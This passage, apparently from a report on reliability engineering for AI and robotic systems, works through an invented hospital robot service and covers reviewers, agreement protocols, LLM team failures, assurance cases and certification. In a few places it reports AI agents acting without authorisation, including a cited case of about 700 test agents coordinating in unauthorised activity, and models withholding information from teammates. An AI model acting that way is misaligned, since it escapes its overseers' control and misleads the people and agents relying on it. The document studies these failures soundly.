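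This is the best evidence that redundancy can make unreliable agents reliable. But before the voting started, people had already divided the task into steps, supplied the strategy, and chosen a puzzle in which two answers are either identical or different. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether agents can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. The hypothetical hospital could use votes like these to decide which lift a robot should take next. Such votes would help less in deciding which of two wards should wait, because copies of an agent that misunderstand the wards' needs in the same way will all vote for the same mistake.

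### A person as the second part

The hospital could instead have its pharmacist review the dispatcher's decisions. If the dispatcher gets a fraction *e* of orders wrong, and she catches a fraction *c* of those errors, the fraction that gets past her is

e × (1 − c)

If 3 per cent of orders contain an error and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors, 0.3 per cent of orders still go wrong. If she catches only half, 1.5 per cent do. If she also wrongly changes 1 in 200 correct decisions, she adds errors to about 0.5 per cent of orders, which is more than she misses when she catches 90 per cent.

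The value of *c* depends on which errors the dispatcher makes as well as on the pharmacist. Suppose half of the dispatcher's errors are obvious and she catches 98 per cent of those, while the rest look plausible and she catches 40 per cent. With an error rate of 3 per cent, 0.93 per cent of orders go wrong after her review. If a new version of the dispatcher makes none of the obvious errors, its error rate halves, but 0.90 per cent of orders still go wrong, because she would have caught nearly all of the obvious errors anyway.

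People who check a machine's work can also make the same mistakes as the machine. Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that test designers may overlook the same cases as programmers. A pharmacist who checks the dispatcher's choice of floor against the outdated table the dispatcher used will approve the wrong floor.

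*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists it among the human conditions that contribute to failures but doesn't estimate how common it is. The paper describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. No single part appears to have failed, but the technician was the last person who could have prevented the mistake.

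The hospital therefore needs to measure how many errors its own reviewer catches, and this gets harder as the dispatcher improves. To show with 95 per cent confidence that she catches at least 90 per cent of errors, the hospital needs to see her catch 29 in a row. If the dispatcher issues 500 orders a day and makes one error a day, this takes about a month. If it makes one error every ten days, this takes more than nine months, and she approves about 5,000 correct orders between errors. She is unlikely to read the last of these as carefully as the first.

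Managers could test a checker more quickly by planting false orders. But if she then sees several errors a day, she may become more careful than usual, and the test will overestimate how many real errors she catches. Managers can avoid this by planting false orders less often, but the test then takes longer.

She also has to act in time. The chance that she prevents a failure is the chance that she notices the error multiplied by the chance that, once she has noticed it, she can intervene soon enough. If she notices 90 per cent of errors but can stop only half of those in time, she prevents 45 per cent. Reviewing 500 orders a day for 30 seconds each would take more than four hours, so she will be under pressure to read faster or let orders wait.

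The time a person has to intervene varies greatly between systems. Participants in Farrell and colleagues' workshop gave subjective ratings of how quickly someone would have to take over in each of their case studies, and these ranged from 1 to 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. A pharmacist may have several minutes to correct an order before a robot leaves. But if a robot is moving at a metre per second towards a staircase four metres away, a nurse who needs 20 seconds to put down what she is doing can't stop it, however good her judgement is. The robot needs its own way of stopping for that hazard, and the nurse can then take her time deciding where it should go next.

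## Collective reliability: coordination, communication and responsibility

Two delivery robots in the invented hospital meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. The specification requires each robot to stop when another is ahead and let it go first. Both stop and stay there until somebody notices. An engineer who tests either robot alone will find that it yields as specified.

The fifth premise of classical reliability fails here even though the robots have no breakdown in common. If each robot follows its specification with probability 1, multiplying the two probabilities predicts that the pair will always work, but the pair fails every time the robots meet. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms this is still a fault, because somebody wrote a rule that doesn't work when both robots follow it, but inspecting one robot can't reveal it.

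Engineers could give the lower-numbered robot right of way, so that the other backs into a side room. Or each robot could choose at random, every ten seconds, between staying put and backing up. The jam clears when exactly one of them backs up, which happens with probability one half in each round, so about 1.6 per cent of jams would remain after a minute. Both solutions can fail if a third robot has pulled up behind the one that needs to reverse.

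### What does "collectively reliable" mean?

The working group on multiple agents at Schloss Dagstuhl asked how the reliability of a whole system relates to that of its agents and of the mechanisms that coordinate them. "Collectively reliable" could mean at least three things:

- Every agent meets its own specification.
- The agents together meet a joint goal.
- The agents meet the joint goal even if up to *f* of them fail.

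The corridor example shows that a system can fail even when every agent meets its specification. A system can also work when one of its agents fails. A robot with a flat battery doesn't meet its specification, but if another robot collects its box in time, the ward still gets its delivery on schedule.

A joint goal is closer to what the wards need. The hospital can also state it as a probability, such as the chance that every urgent medicine arrives within 15 minutes throughout a month. But meeting that goal for a month doesn't show that the system can cope with a breakdown, because there may not have been any. Agents can also coordinate well towards the wrong goal, so good coordination isn't enough for collective reliability. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI test agents had coordinated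 in unauthorised activity.

Tolerance of *f* failures supports a claim about the future. If the hospital has shown that its service survives any *f* failures, then

P(joint goal met) ≥ P(at most f agents fail)

Suppose a team has ten robots but needs only eight, and each robot has an independent 95 per cent chance of lasting the day. All ten last on 60 per cent of days, but at least eight last on about 99 per cent. Whether the team can keep working also depends on how a robot fails. If it stops in its charging bay, the other nine can carry on, but if it stops in the only lift, it may halt them all.

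The most useful definition of collective reliability is the probability of meeting the joint goal. Tolerance of failures is evidence for that reliability. A hospital that published only the number of robot failures its system can tolerate, *f*, would leave out the probability that more than *f* robots fail.

### What a group can ensure

The Dagstuhl group also asked which languages could express collective properties. Ordinary temporal logic can state that the corridor eventually clears, but not who is able to bring this about. *Alternating-time temporal logic*, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, adds an operator for groups. The formula

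⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ ◇clear

means that robots A and B together can ensure that the corridor eventually clears, whatever anyone else does.

In a simple model, each robot repeatedly chooses to hold its ground or back up, and the corridor clears once exactly one of them backs up. The formula is true in this model because A can hold while B backs up. But ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ◇clear is false because B might make the same choice as A every time, and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ ◇clear is false for the same reason.

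A true formula shows that the robots have a way out, but they may still not take it. The original robots could physically have cleared the corridor, but their rules never allowed it. The 2012 paper that supplied the notation φ[α]ψ for plans deals with this by considering only the strategies that an agent's plan library allows. If both robots' libraries contain only waiting, the pair can't clear the corridor.

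Checking gets much harder when the robots can't see everything. A strategy must then prescribe the same action in any two situations that a robot can't tell apart. If the robots also remember everything they have observed, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every finite model. In 2011, Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Ţiplea published a proof that shows how to turn any computer program into a model in which a group can succeed exactly when the program never halts. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

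The result concerns whether a suitable strategy exists. If engineers have already written the robots' rules, and the rules need only a finite memory, a model checker can still search the resulting states in the usual way. If engineers need to find a strategy, they can limit the search to strategies without memory. A robot that distinguishes eight situations and has two actions has 256 (2^8) such strategies, so two such robots give 65,536 combinations to check. If none of them works, robots with memory might still succeed.

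### Agreement when some agents mislead the others

Coordination often requires agents to agree, and a faulty agent may send conflicting messages to different agents. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that if up to *f* agents can be faulty in arbitrary ways, the others can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 agents in total. Computer scientists call such faults *Byzantine*, after the same researchers' later story about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

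Suppose the dispatcher tells two robots either "go" or "wait". Healthy robots must do the same thing, and must obey the dispatcher if it is healthy. The robots check by comparing the messages they received. Robot 1 receives "go" from the dispatcher, but robot 2 reports that the dispatcher told it to wait.

Either robot 2 or the dispatcher must be faulty, and robot 1 can't tell which. If robot 2 is faulty, the dispatcher is healthy and robot 1 must obey its order to go. Robot 1 must therefore go whenever it receives these messages. But if the dispatcher is faulty and really did tell robot 2 to wait, robot 2 must wait by the same reasoning, so the two healthy robots do different things.

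Adding a third robot solves the problem. Each robot compares what the dispatcher told it with what each of the other two robots claims to have heard, and follows the majority of these three reports. If the dispatcher is healthy and one robot is faulty, at least two of the three reports are right. If the dispatcher is faulty, all three robots are healthy and work from the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

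By this bound, a group of ten can tolerate three faulty members. The bound assumes that agents know who sent each message and that messages arrive within a known time. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that when message delays have no limit, no deterministic method can guarantee agreement if even one agent might stop. This is because the other agents can't tell a stopped agent from a slow one.

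Unforgeable signatures relax the requirement when delays have a known limit. Robot 2 could then show robot 1 the dispatcher's signed order to wait. Each robot would see both orders, conclude that the dispatcher had contradicted itself, and use an agreed default, such as waiting.

The bound also doesn't account for how likely it is that more than *f* agents are faulty. If all ten agents use the same language model, one badly worded notice might mislead them all. They could also all agree on something false, such as that the heart ward is still on the third floor.

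### How teams of language models fail

These theorems apply to agents that follow a fixed protocol. Language-model agents often coordinate in ordinary prose, so researchers have had to study how such teams fail by reading their messages. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. They identified 14 types of failure by closely studying 150 records with the help of human experts.

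Their annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators would agree 20 per cent of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed about 90 per cent of the time. The categories are therefore fairly clear, though annotators can agree on what went wrong without finding the cause.

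*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), using just over 200 records, attributes 42 per cent of failures to problems of specification, such as ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles. It attributes 37 per cent to misalignment between agents and 21 per cent to inadequate checking of results. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a team fails.

In *LumiMAS* (2025), the misalignment category includes agents that withhold important information, ignore what another agent tells them, or restart a conversation and lose its context. In the invented hospital, one agent might notice that a lift is out of service and not report it. Or it might report the fault, and another agent might send a robot to the lift anyway. Testing each agent alone could easily miss both problems.

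Discussion can also make a team worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's views until the correct minority view disappeared. In another case, the later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found substantial evidence.

Agents that work for different owners can fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists several that have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, including when an agent doesn't discover that another agent has the ability it needs. The hospital's dispatcher might search for a courier to carry an urgent blood sample without learning that an ambulance company's agent could arrange one.

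Cemri and colleagues argue that better models would not solve all these problems, because even an organisation of sophisticated individuals can fail if its structure is flawed. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the passage. Some evidence supports their view. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports tests of eight models instructed to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

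To separate poor cooperation from poor ability, the experimenters automated one side of the communication. They found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by withholding it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked ability, and small rewards for sharing helped those that didn't cooperate. OpenAI released o3 and o3-mini in 2025, and newer models may cooperate better. But a hospital can't assume that a model will cooperate well because it scores well alone.

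### When extra agents help

A fair comparison between a team and a single agent has to give both the same resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept the instructions, tools and computing budget constant across 260 configurations, which covered six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work independently and pool their results, agents that talk to each other directly, agents under a central coordinator, and a mixture of the last two.

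Compared with the single agent, the results range from a gain of 80.8 per cent for centrally coordinated teams on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0 per cent for independent agents on a planning game. These changes are relative, so if a single agent solved 40 per cent of tasks, the gain would raise that rate to 72 per cent and the loss would lower it to 12 per cent.

All four kinds of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than the single agent at planning. This is probably because each step of a plan limits what the next step can be, whereas agents can analyse different parts of a company's finances at the same time. The hypothetical hospital might benefit from ten agents that each check one ward's stock, but probably not from ten that each plan one stretch of the same robot's route.

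Coordination also affected how mistakes spread. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centrally coordinated teams amplified them 4.4 times because the coordinator checked results before combining them. The invented dispatcher could do the same for the hospital, but then its failure alone could stop every delivery.

The journal article *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) reports that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent already solved more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together on programming did worse than one.

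The figure of 45 per cent is a rough guide. The statistical model behind these patterns explains about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the test configurations. Teams and single agents also had equal budgets, so each team had to divide its budget among its members. A hospital willing to pay more for a team than for a single agent might see better results than these.

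### What gets lost in a handoff

Agents in a team have to share what they know through messages, which can leave things out. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, proved that a team whose agents obtain no new information cannot beat an ideal decision-maker who has all the original evidence, because messages can preserve that evidence but can't add to it.

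They also derived a formula for the loss. If Y is the right answer, H the original information and M the message, the loss under a logarithmic scoring rule is

I(Y; H | M)

This is how much H would still reveal about Y to someone who already had M. Suppose an order in the hospital example is equally likely to be for any of four wards, two on each of two floors. The full order identifies the ward. If the dispatcher's summary mentions only the floor, the next agent must guess between two wards, and one bit is lost. If that agent then reports only that there is something to deliver, a second bit is lost, and the last agent will choose the right ward a quarter of the time.

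To test the theory, Ao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They compared a single agent with chains in which each agent passed a message in prose to the next:

| Agents in the chain | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. But this was a severe test, since only the first agent saw the question, and in the chain of three that agent was told to analyse it without answering. Designers of real teams can usually let later agents look at the original task again. These results therefore show how much accuracy a badly designed handoff can lose, but they do not measure the loss from an ordinary one.

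Changing the message format from prose to a probability for each option raised the accuracy of three-agent chains from 58.1 to 75.2 per cent on 50 of the questions. However, an agent that assigns a probability to every option has practically answered the question already, so the others had little left to do.

The experiment also supports the distinction between new information and more discussion. On questions about fictional entities, a single agent got 24.3 per cent right without help and 82.7 per cent with a lookup tool. On the ordinary questions, access to Wikipedia didn't raise its score, presumably because the model already knew most of what it could find there.

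The theorem compares teams with an ideal reasoner, whereas a real model may make more mistakes as its record of earlier work grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off between continuing with a long record and handing the job to a new agent. Suppose an agent's long record reduces its chance of finishing a half-done job from 90 to 70 per cent. A new agent that starts from a short summary avoids that twenty-point loss but loses ten points by relying on the summary. Its chance of finishing is therefore 80 per cent, which makes the handoff worthwhile.

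Designers can also standardize how agents hand off work. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system of agents that runs computer simulations, the agents pass on work only through structured documents, and an engineer approves both the problem specification and the plan. The agent that carries out the plan doesn't receive the problem specification again, so the engineer has to notice anything the plan leaves out.

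Restrictions are a particular worry because a handoff could weaken them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests handoffs that, for example, summarise an order to stop as a caveat or turn a named person's duty into an optional check. In the invented hospital, "do not send until the pharmacist confirms the dose" might become "dose awaiting confirmation", and a robot could leave with the box before the pharmacist has confirmed it.

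Task completion rates can hide this problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some centrally controlled teams, even when those teams completed more of their work. If the hospital counted only completed deliveries, it would record such a change as an improvement.

### Messages that others can rely on

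The Dagstuhl participants' standards of being truthful, having current knowledge and honouring commitments apply between robots as well as between robots and people. Suppose a robot tells a nurse that it will reach her ward in five minutes. The message is truthful if it gives the robot's own estimate, but the estimate may be poor, so the hospital should compare such estimates with actual arrival times.

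Information also goes out of date in transit. If people call a free lift at random, once a minute on average, the message "the lift is free" is still correct after 20 seconds with probability exp(−20/60), or 72 per cent. A robot that receives the message needs to know when the sender last checked the lift.

A robot may be right to break its promise to the nurse if an emergency comes up. It should then tell her, so that she can fetch the medicine herself. The hospital could count how many promises its robots keep, but this measure alone would favour a robot that always promises to arrive within two hours.

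The participants also wanted transparency, so that people know what an agent is for, which values it applies and what happens to their data. They proposed remedies including training for people and explanations from the agent. For example, a nurse can plan better if she or he knows that "five minutes" excludes waiting for the lift.

Barke and Murali suggest that two agents should not jointly commit to a plan unless each knows the plan and knows that the other knows it. If robot A sends robot B a plan for clearing the corridor and receives B's acknowledgement, both conditions hold.

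But B can't detect whether its acknowledgement arrived. If it didn't, B may follow the plan while A does nothing. A further acknowledgement from A would leave A with the same problem. Engineers can instead choose a plan that is safe for one robot to follow alone, such as B backing into a side room, so that a lost acknowledgement does no harm.

A message also has to arrive in time. In the special issue that followed the seminar, Calvaresi and colleagues examined why agents miss strict deadlines. They blamed general-purpose schedulers inside the agents, and communication software and negotiation protocols that don't guarantee timing. After testing their own model in a simulator, they concluded that agents need better internal scheduling, a negotiation protocol that suits the deadlines, and a network with an upper limit on delay.

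A low average delay is no substitute for that limit. Suppose a robot travelling at 1 metre per second asks for right of way 10 metres before a junction and needs 2 metres to stop. It must have an answer within 8 seconds. If the negotiation takes three messages of at most 2 seconds each and 1 second of computing, the answer will arrive within 7 seconds. If 2 seconds is only the average time per message, some answers will come too late, so the robot needs a rule for what to do when no answer has arrived, such as stopping before the junction.

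### Who is responsible for the blocked corridor?

The Dagstuhl group's last question was how to allocate responsibility to individual agents when the system is unreliable. One approach starts from a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Hana Chockler and Halpern extended in 2004 to measure an agent's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome:

1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that agent did.

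If robot A had backed up while B waited, the corridor would have cleared. Nothing else needs to change, so *k* is 0 and A's degree of responsibility is 1. The same is true of B and of the engineer who wrote the yielding rule, because a better rule would have prevented the jam. The three degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of the blame.

The result is different if two robots park in front of a fire door that either could block alone. Moving one robot makes a difference only if the other has moved too, so *k* is 1 and each robot has a degree of 1/2. The robots in the corridor have a higher degree because either could have ended the jam by itself, given what the other did.

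The causal definition takes B's waiting as given, but A had to choose without knowing what B would do. In the terms of alternating-time temporal logic, A alone could not ensure that the corridor cleared. The causal definition therefore helps explain the jam, but A's abilities and information are a better basis for judging its decision.

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. If the engineer thought there was a 20 per cent chance that two robots would meet and jam, their degree of blame is 0.2. An investigator could instead use the probability that a competent engineer would have given, which is close to 1 for ten robots in narrow corridors.

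Suppose robots A and B come from different manufacturers. Each manufacturer can show that its own robot yields correctly, but neither knew that the hospital would buy the other's. Only the hospital could have foreseen that the robots would meet, so it should name someone in advance to be responsible for the rules between them. That person will also need logs of the messages each robot sent and received, to distinguish a robot that ignored a request to back up from one that never received it.

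## Combining proofs, tests and field data into one claim

Suppose the invented hospital has three good results about its robots. A proof shows that two robots never enter the lift together. The dispatcher handled 97 per cent of 1,000 test orders correctly. Over the past year, 99.8 per cent of urgent medicines arrived on time. A manager who wants a single figure could average 100, 97 and 99.8 and report 98.9 per cent, but this isn't the probability of anything, because each result covers something different:

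| Result | What it covers | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every run of a model that meets the stated assumptions | The building differs from the model |
| Test pass rate | A fixed list of tasks | Real orders differ from the list |
| Field failure rate | The deliveries that took place, under that year's software and conditions | New software, new wards, or failures nobody recorded |

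The second and third figures can both be right. The testers may have picked unusually hard orders, or the pharmacist may have corrected the dispatcher's mistakes before ward staff noticed them. To use all three results, the hospital has to work out which part of its claim each one supports.

### An assurance case for the robots

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, and the assumptions behind that reasoning. Engineers often draw it as a tree. For example, the developers of the underwater vehicle in Farrell and colleagues' case studies used Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format.

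The hospital could claim that at most 1 urgent medicine in 100 arrives more than 15 minutes after the order, as long as the floors are dry and both lifts work. It would argue that a medicine is late only if the dispatcher fails, the robot is slow, or robots jam at the lift.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher picks a suitable robot within a minute on all but 0.3% of urgent orders | 998 replayed orders without a failure | Future orders resemble the old ones |
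| The robot reaches the ward within 14 minutes of setting off on all but 0.4% of trips, apart from jams | 748 trips without a late arrival | The corridors get no busier |
| Robots jam at the lift on at most 0.2% of trips | A proof that the reservation queue never jams if every message arrives, and 1,497 trips without a lost message | The real lift behaves like the model |

The three limits add up to 0.9 per cent, which leaves 0.1 per cent for causes that nobody listed.

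Each limit has 95 per cent confidence, but the three together do not. If each series of tests has a 5 per cent chance of passing a part that is only just too unreliable, the chance that at least one does so could reach 15 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence in all three limits, the hospital needs about 98.3 per cent in each, which raises the total number of trials from 3,243 to about 4,400.

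Testing the complete service would take only 299 urgent deliveries, all on time. Breaking the claim into parts is still useful before the service opens, when nobody can run those deliveries, and later, when only one part changes.

The argument is the weakest part of this case. The table has no row for a pharmacist who takes ten minutes to load the box, and none of the 3,243 trials would reveal the omission, though a reviewer who knows the pharmacy might spot it quickly.

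*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops, adds that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. It says the argument should state what it doesn't guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in that context. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* similarly proposes a written "reliability case" that lists the events, such as a new model or tool, after which its evidence expires.

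### Assumptions and guarantees

The lift proof needs messages to arrive, so some other part of the system has to deliver them. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, engineers write down such a dependency for every part. If the part's assumption A holds, it provides its guarantee G. Two parts fit together if the first one's guarantee implies the second one's assumption:

A₁ → G₁, G₁ → A₂, A₂ → G₂

The first assumption, A₁, is then enough to ensure the final guarantee, G₂.

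In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues illustrate this with a four-component autonomous rover. Engineers verify each component with whichever technique suits it best. They state its assumptions and guarantees in first-order logic, a general mathematical language, to connect results from different techniques.

Suppose a rover has a vision system and a route planner. Tests show that the vision system locates every rock to within 20 centimetres. A proof shows that the planner avoids all rocks if it knows their positions to within 10 centimetres. Both results are correct, but the rover can still hit a rock. Engineers can find this mismatch before anyone drives the rover by comparing the accuracy shown in the tests with the accuracy assumed in the proof.

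The method also works with probabilities. If the vision system meets its guarantee on 98 per cent of drives, and the planner succeeds on 99 per cent of *those* drives, both succeed on about 97 per cent. Multiplying the two figures is correct even if the failures are related, because the planner's figure covers only drives on which the vision system worked. But engineers have to measure the planner's figure on such drives, not on perfect hand-drawn maps.

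Proofs that rely on circular assumptions can be invalid. If each robot in the blocked corridor guarantees to back up once the other has, both can keep their guarantees by standing still for ever. Circular reasoning can validly show that a bad event won't happen if each robot's guarantee at one moment depends only on what the other did earlier and both start in a safe state, but it can't show that either robot will ever move.

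### Grasping space debris

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) applied several techniques to the debris-grasping arm mentioned earlier, which grips the engine nozzle of a spent rocket stage and pulls it closer. They began verifying the software when it was nearly finished. They started with two requirements: the arm should grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and the spacecraft should not collide with it. They derived 18 more detailed requirements from these and wrote all 20 in a restricted form of English that a NASA tool translates into temporal logic.

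They then proved five requirements about how the software processes the camera's image and chooses a grasp. They proved, for example, that the chosen grasp is always among the candidates and has the best angle. For these proofs they rewrote the algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny lacked the libraries that the real Python program used, so they wrote simplified versions. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, whereas the Python program rounds.

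The proofs require that the image, a cloud of points, is never empty. In the Dafny version, a filter that would remove every point therefore returns the unfiltered cloud. This makes the proof possible, but the proof applies to the spacecraft only if the Python filter does the same.

Formal requirements can also be weaker than the sentences they came from. One of the 20 was that the software should generate "several" candidate grasps. Its formal version requires at least zero candidates, so a program that never generated any would satisfy it.

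Runtime monitors covered eight requirements, including one of the five that the team had proved. The monitors also checked that the point cloud wasn't empty, which the proofs had assumed. The team ran them on log files after each trial, not during it.

The simulated arm met the requirements. To check that the monitors worked, the team reduced the grip force to 40 newtons, below the required 180. The target slipped, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported violations. The proofs were still correct, because the software had chosen a good grasp but the gripper had held the target too weakly.

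On the physical testbed, the monitors reported violations of the same two requirements without any deliberate fault. The arm's safety mode didn't allow it to pull as far as the required 0.3 metres. The 180 newtons turned out to be the gripper's maximum force, which it couldn't always reach. The team changed the requirements, lowering the minimum distance to 0.2 and allowing any force from 100 to 180 newtons. (The paper gives the distances in metres in one place and centimetres in another. The formal requirement contains only the number, so no tool would notice.)

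Engineers can reasonably change a requirement after the system has violated it if the old requirement was wrong. Without that condition, they could make any system pass by rewriting its requirements to match what it does. Here the team chose the new range of forces from experiments.

The team neither proved nor monitored three of the requirements. They placed the camera at the right distance by hand, watched the arm to check its path, and kept the target still. In orbit the target may be moving, and they acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to detect this.

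### Handing over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked the results of different techniques against one another. They studied BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg, holds it out and says that it is ready. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently.

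The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95 per cent for a hypothetical factory, or 60 per cent for a laboratory. The team checked it in three ways:

- The probabilistic model checker PRISM explored every path through a model of about 300 lines.
- A simulator ran the robot's real code with a simulated person, but covered only a sample of the possible situations.
- Experiments with the real robot were the most realistic, but the team could run far fewer of them.

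Webster and colleagues compared success rates first because two techniques could both return "yes" to a simple question and still give considerably different results for how the robot behaves. When results differed, they looked for mistakes in the models, the tools and the way they had expressed the requirement. They report finding discrepancies this way and revising the models and requirements until all three techniques agreed.

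Such corrections were necessary because the team had no measurements or hardware specifications for the original model and guessed that each of the three sensors was 95 per cent accurate. If the sensors err independently, all three correctly recognise a ready person only 86 per cent of the time, which is too low for the factory. A second independent reading raises this to 98 per cent, so whether the robot meets the requirement depends on how many readings it has time to take.

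Extra readings also increase the chance of dropping the leg. If the person is holding the leg correctly but looking away, then on the same figures the sensors wrongly report that everything is fine on 4.5 per cent of readings. The chance of at least one such error in ten readings is 37 per cent. The errors may not be independent, since one motion-tracking system supplies both the gaze and the hand position.

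In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues ask how engineers can be sure that different techniques are verifying the same property. In the handover study, a written requirement differs from its logical version. The written one requires the robot to hand over the leg if the person is ready, while the logical one applies only if the robot has registered that the person is ready. If a sensor fails to detect that the person is ready, the robot violates the written requirement but not the logical one.

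Agreement between a model and real results also counts for less if engineers adjusted the model to match those results. Suppose 18 out of 20 real handovers succeed, and the engineers then change the model's sensor accuracy until it predicts 90 per cent success. That prediction adds no new evidence, because it was fitted to the same 20 handovers. The adjusted model does provide new evidence if it then correctly predicts the success rate with a heavier table leg.

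### Adding prior confidence to failure-free operation

A proof can give an assessor confidence before any tests begin. Conservative Bayesian inference, which the assessor of the lift controller used, can combine that confidence with evidence from failure-free operation. In that earlier example, the assessor started with some confidence that the controller had no faults. An assessor of the robots' lift system might be more cautious and, after reading the proof and checking the model, be 90 per cent sure that the system fails on at most 1 trip in 10,000.

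Let θ be this confidence, ε the failure probability that it concerns, and *p* the limit the hospital wants to claim. The most pessimistic belief that fits the assessor's statement is that the system fails with probability exactly ε if the assessor is right, and only just more than *p* if not. After *n* trips without a failure, the confidence that the limit holds is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

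To be 95 per cent confident that the system fails on at most 1 trip in 1,000, the assessor needs 830 trips without a failure. If the assessor was only 70 per cent sure at the start, the number rises to 2,329. At 50 per cent it rises to 3,270, so the proof does not reduce the testing needed compared with a classical test, which takes 2,995 trips and requires no prior belief. However, the 95 per cent in a classical test means something different.

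Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 might be 90 per cent sure that it is zero. A single failed trip rules out zero, so under this most pessimistic belief the assessor loses all confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound. To keep some, the assessor has to say more in advance about which small failure probabilities are plausible.

Assessors must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the 90 per cent came partly from watching 500 successful trips, those trips can't also count towards the 830.

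### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

In 2011, Nancy Leveson criticized safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

Failure-free operation can be good evidence, but it can also discourage people from looking for a fault that is already there. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

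Bias can also distort test results without anyone lying. A robot that fails on 1 trip in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trips without a failure. If engineers dismiss each unsuccessful series as a "set-up problem" and allow themselves three attempts, their chance of reporting a perfect series rises to 75 per cent.

Bias also occurs outside assurance cases, and a written case at least gives critics a list of assumptions to challenge. But someone has to be assigned to challenge them. The hospital could ask engineers who didn't build the robots to look for a late delivery that the argument doesn't explain, and could decide before each trial which results would make it withdraw the claim.

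### What regulators certify

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination of whether a system complies with regulations. They describe it as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. Regulators rely on standards, but in 2020 Fisher and colleagues found that most standards contained little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty, and that nobody could yet convert a written standard into a specification for verification tools.

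One proposal is for regulators to specify what a system must do and must never do, and for certification to consider reactions, rules and principles separately. Measured stopping distances, for example, could support certification of only the reactions layer.

Even a precise rule needs interpretation. Drawing on standards for industrial, personal care and collaborative robots, Webster and colleagues required BERT 2's hand to move at less than 250 millimetres per second when the robot is within 10 centimetres of a person. At that speed the hand could cover those 10 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, so a sensor that updates once a second would detect the person too late. Engineers also have to decide which parts of the robot and the person to measure between.

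UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case, an argument that the product is safe. Developers must make this argument, have it assessed independently, and keep checking it against data from use. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate, so two compliant products may differ greatly in reliability.

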